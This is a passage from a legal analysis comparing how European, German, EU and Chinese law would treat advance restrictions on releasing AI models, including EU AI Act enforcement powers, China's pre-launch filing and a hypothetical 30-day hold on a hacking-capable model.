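The licensing clause in Article 10 doesn't mention AI developers, and including them would make little difference to them. The clause mainly lets states pursue an aim that Article 10 doesn't list elsewhere, the quality and balance of programmes. A law against releasing dangerous hacking tools doesn't need that aim, because Article 10 already lists public safety. *NIT* would be more useful to a government that wanted chatbots to give politically balanced answers. That government would still have to explain why people can't get another opinion from another chatbot, and why a rule for news bulletins on five channels should apply to millions of private conversations.

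### Stopping publication in advance

The European Convention on Human Rights allows prior restraints, but the European Court of Human Rights said in *Kablis v. Russia* that only exceptional circumstances justify them. A law must tightly control the scope of any ban and provide effective review by a judge. The Council of Europe's *‘Prior Restraints’ and Freedom of Expression* (2018) collects cases in which governments did not meet these requirements. France let its interior minister ban publications of foreign origin, and one association waited more than nine years for a final court decision. A Turkish judge barred a newspaper from repeating a quotation from a presidential candidate, and the order lasted more than ten months, including part of the election.

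Even a short ban on publication can be excessive. Turkish courts repeatedly suspended four newspapers for between 15 days and a month for publishing what they considered terrorist propaganda. The Strasbourg court called this censorship in *Ürper and Others v. Turkey* (2009), because the orders blocked future issues whose contents nobody yet knew. The Turkish courts could instead have confiscated particular issues or restricted particular articles.

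In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the British film board's refusal to classify *Visions of Ecstasy*, a video that showed a saint in an erotic scene with Christ. Without a classification, nobody could legally sell it. The court ruled this way partly because people could copy and lend the video once it was on sale, and the authorities would then lose control over who saw it. A government could use the same reasoning to defend examining model weights before a developer publishes them. The decision is a weaker precedent for holding back an important source of information, because the court gave Britain wide discretion in a case about religious offence.

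Germany's constitution is stricter than the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 5 says "There shall be no censorship", which the Federal Constitutional Court interprets as a ban on advance censorship, meaning that officials may not require people to submit a work and wait for approval of its content. The state can punish unlawful speech after publication under general laws, such as those against insults or Nazi propaganda, but those laws can't justify advance censorship. A German court, unlike the European Court of Human Rights, therefore doesn't weigh the danger of a publication against the burden of an approval requirement.

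The ban allows some official checks. In 1972 the same court upheld a requirement that film importers give a federal office a copy of each film, because they could distribute the film without waiting for the office's approval. Germany also has age ratings for films, but a distributor that skips the rating can generally still show its film to adults.

A German statute that made developers wait to release a model while officials read its answers about viruses would probably violate the ban on censorship in Article 5 of the German constitution, if those answers counted as protected works. Requiring a test of whether the model can break into a network looks less like censorship of content. The ban also has limited force against EU law, because German judges normally apply the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of the German constitution where an EU regulation fully harmonises a subject.

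### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. According to the European Commission, the rules for these models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Developers' basic duties are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

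The act imposes more duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, this notice can come before training ends. A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model with comparable abilities.

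Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission says the risks include chemical and biological attacks, hacking, loss of control, "harmful manipulation" and threats to fundamental rights. The last two relate more closely to speech than the others do. They are also much less precise than the dollar and casualty figures in SB 53, so an American court would be more likely to find them vague.

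The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the amendment didn't suspend or delay the general-purpose duties.

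The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model. Article 93 of the act lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

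The AI Office took its first enforcement step in late August, when it sent formal questions to developers, including more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their further duties. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began.

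### Whether the AI Act requires approval

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Even if it can, the act doesn't require a developer to wait for an evaluation or get permission. A company that has notified the Commission and done its own safety work can launch when it chooses. In this respect the act is more like the German rule on imported films than the British system for videos.

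The Commission can still influence a launch. If officials privately tell a developer that they have serious concerns, the developer may delay the release rather than risk a recall. Most leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also signed a voluntary code of practice that shows how to comply, though Meta refused (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Signatories give the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of release, so officials often learn about a model early enough to object. This pressure differs from an unexplained phone call from the White House because a published statute defines what the Commission can demand and what happens if a developer refuses.

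A developer that objected to a recall could ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The recall would stay in force during the case unless the developer also obtained a temporary order suspending it. *Freedman* requires the censor to go to court, but the EU leaves that to the developer. According to the act's recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers should have the procedural rights in an earlier regulation on product safety. That regulation generally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases.

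### Proportionality under the EU Charter

The General Court would test the recall against the Charter, which protects freedom of expression in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Any limit on either right must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, serve a recognised public interest, and go no further than necessary. A developer could rely on Article 16 even if the court doubted that a model's answers were expression. The US Constitution has no equally useful protection for a company that only wants to sell its product.

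In 2022, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reviewed a copyright directive that effectively required large platforms to automatically scan users' uploads before they appeared. Poland argued that this violated freedom of expression. The court agreed that the scanning limited that freedom but upheld the rule because the directive protected lawful uploads and gave users a way to complain. The court would not have accepted a filter that couldn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material. If the European Commission made a developer block answers about dangerous viruses, the developer could cite this ruling to argue that students and doctors must still get answers.

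Another decision that year is more helpful to the Commission. After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU governments banned broadcasts by the Russian state channel RT without first hearing from its French branch. The General Court upheld the ban because the war was urgent and the ban was temporary. A private developer's chatbot is very different from a state broadcaster supporting an invasion, but the ruling suggests that EU judges would tolerate a fast, temporary order in a real emergency.

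The EU has already applied proportionality to a limit on what AI systems may produce. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems whose developers haven't taken reasonable precautions against it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defends the ban as "closely tailored", because the rule on adults' images covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people and allows those made with consent. A legislature's defence of its own law doesn't bind a court, but these limits answer many of the objections an overbreadth challenge to Minnesota's similar law would raise. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

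### China's filing system

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, officials must accept the filing before the service can launch, so it is more than registration.

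The company tests the model itself or hires someone to do so. It then sends the regulator's provincial office the results, the test questions, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data. Provincial officials try the model, and then the national regulator reviews it itself. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. Companies that build an app on a model already on the list can usually follow a shorter local procedure.

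A 2024 technical standard, which has since become a national standard, lists 31 risks that companies should test for. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism and spreading obscenity. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

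The company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions sampled from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Two more tests measure refusals. If the company samples 300 questions that the model should refuse, the model must refuse at least 285. If the company samples 300 harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and geography, the model may refuse no more than 15. The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

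China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch without stopping the industry, but not that reviewers can measure the most serious dangers. The standard mainly covers the content of answers and has no comparable score for a model's ability to break into computer networks. The measures may also not apply to a developer that publishes weights without running a public service.

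China's standard shows how easily one procedure can cover both safety and political content. The same staff can ask a model about explosives and about Taiwan, and record both results as safety scores. American opponents of licensing could cite China as an example of safety review turning into political censorship, but the comparison is only partly fair. China's rules included political content from the start, and a statute limited to hacking tests wouldn't acquire a rule about the national image by accident.

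China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech in Article 35, but no Chinese court can strike down a law for violating it. If officials reject a company's filing, the company therefore has little prospect of winning a free-speech case. The interim measures also set no deadline for the review. In the United States, the political part of the standard would fail as viewpoint discrimination. It would almost certainly fail at the European Court of Human Rights too, because a ban on "harming the national image" is vague and restricts political speech, where the court allows governments very little discretion.

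### A 30-day hold on a hacking model

Suppose a safety agency tests a new model on 100 copies of company networks, and the model breaks into 40 of them without human help. A statute lets the agency delay the release of any model that breaks into more than 25 of the copies, for 30 days and without renewal. Software companies use the time to repair the flaws the model found. The developer planned to offer the model only through its own website.

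| Question | United States | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Does free-speech law apply? | Uncertain, though users can claim a right to receive answers | Probably, because Article 10 expressly protects receiving information |
| Is the rule clear enough? | Yes, because the score limits officials' discretion | Yes, for the same reason |
| Is the aim acceptable? | Yes, preventing attacks is at least an important interest | Yes, as public safety and the prevention of crime |
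| How strict is the review? | Probably intermediate scrutiny, because the score measures what the software does | Proportionality, with close attention because the hold comes before publication |
| What must the courts offer? | A prompt decision if the developer sues | Effective review, including a way to suspend the hold |
| Likely result | Lawful if Congress authorised it and the evidence is sound | Lawful if a milder measure wouldn't work |

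The developer's best European precedent is *Ürper*, in which the Strasbourg court found newspaper suspensions of a month or less excessive. The agency could reply that the Turkish courts punished newspapers for past articles by blocking future ones that nobody had read, whereas it has tested this model and measured a specific ability. The agency would have more difficulty if the developer offered to launch on time with the hacking functions switched off. If switching them off worked, the Strasbourg court would probably consider a hold on the whole model disproportionate. An American court applying intermediate scrutiny wouldn't automatically require the least restrictive rule, but it would still ask the agency to justify a 30-day delay for people who want the model for other uses, such as help with an essay.

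The results differ more if the agency holds the model because it explains software flaws too clearly. An American judge would probably switch to strict scrutiny. A Strasbourg judge would ask the same questions as before and could give weight to the hold's limited length and the technical subject. A German judge reviewing a national law might find that the hold is advance censorship, without considering proportionality.

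The Convention therefore leaves a legislature somewhat freer to order this hold than the First Amendment does, but the EU's AI Act contains no automatic waiting period. To stop the launch, the Commission would have to act under Article 93 and usually give the developer ten working days to respond. The developer could release the model during that time.
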